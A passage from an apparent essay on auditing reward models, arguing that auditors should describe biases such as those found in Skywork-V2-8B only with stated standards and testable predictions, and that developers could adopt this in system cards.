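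A report can avoid attitude words and still not be neutral. "Bias" suggests a fault, so an auditor who uses the word has to say by what standard. One of the ten biases that held up in Skywork-V2-8B was a lean towards replies suggesting that distressed believers in conspiracy theories talk to a mental health professional. The judge preferred replies without this advice, but many people would think it sensible. Auditors' own values can also influence which description they choose, as the discussion of charity showed.

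An auditor can reasonably be expected to use an attitude word only to summarise results that the report also gives, and to state a prediction whose failure would prove the summary wrong. The auditor in the job example could write that the reward model "favours closeness to relatives in career advice" and predict the same tendency with users who are deciding where to retire. If that prediction failed, the auditor would keep the finding about jobs and drop any broader wording.

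Developers could follow the same rule in system cards, the documents they publish when they release a model. OpenAI published its account of the goblins as a separate article. Sodhi and colleagues, whose work appeared on OpenAI's alignment blog, train a system to turn a reward model's behaviour into a rubric, a list of criteria that a person can inspect. An outside assessor could test each criterion by rewriting replies, without first deciding whether the reward model cares about it.
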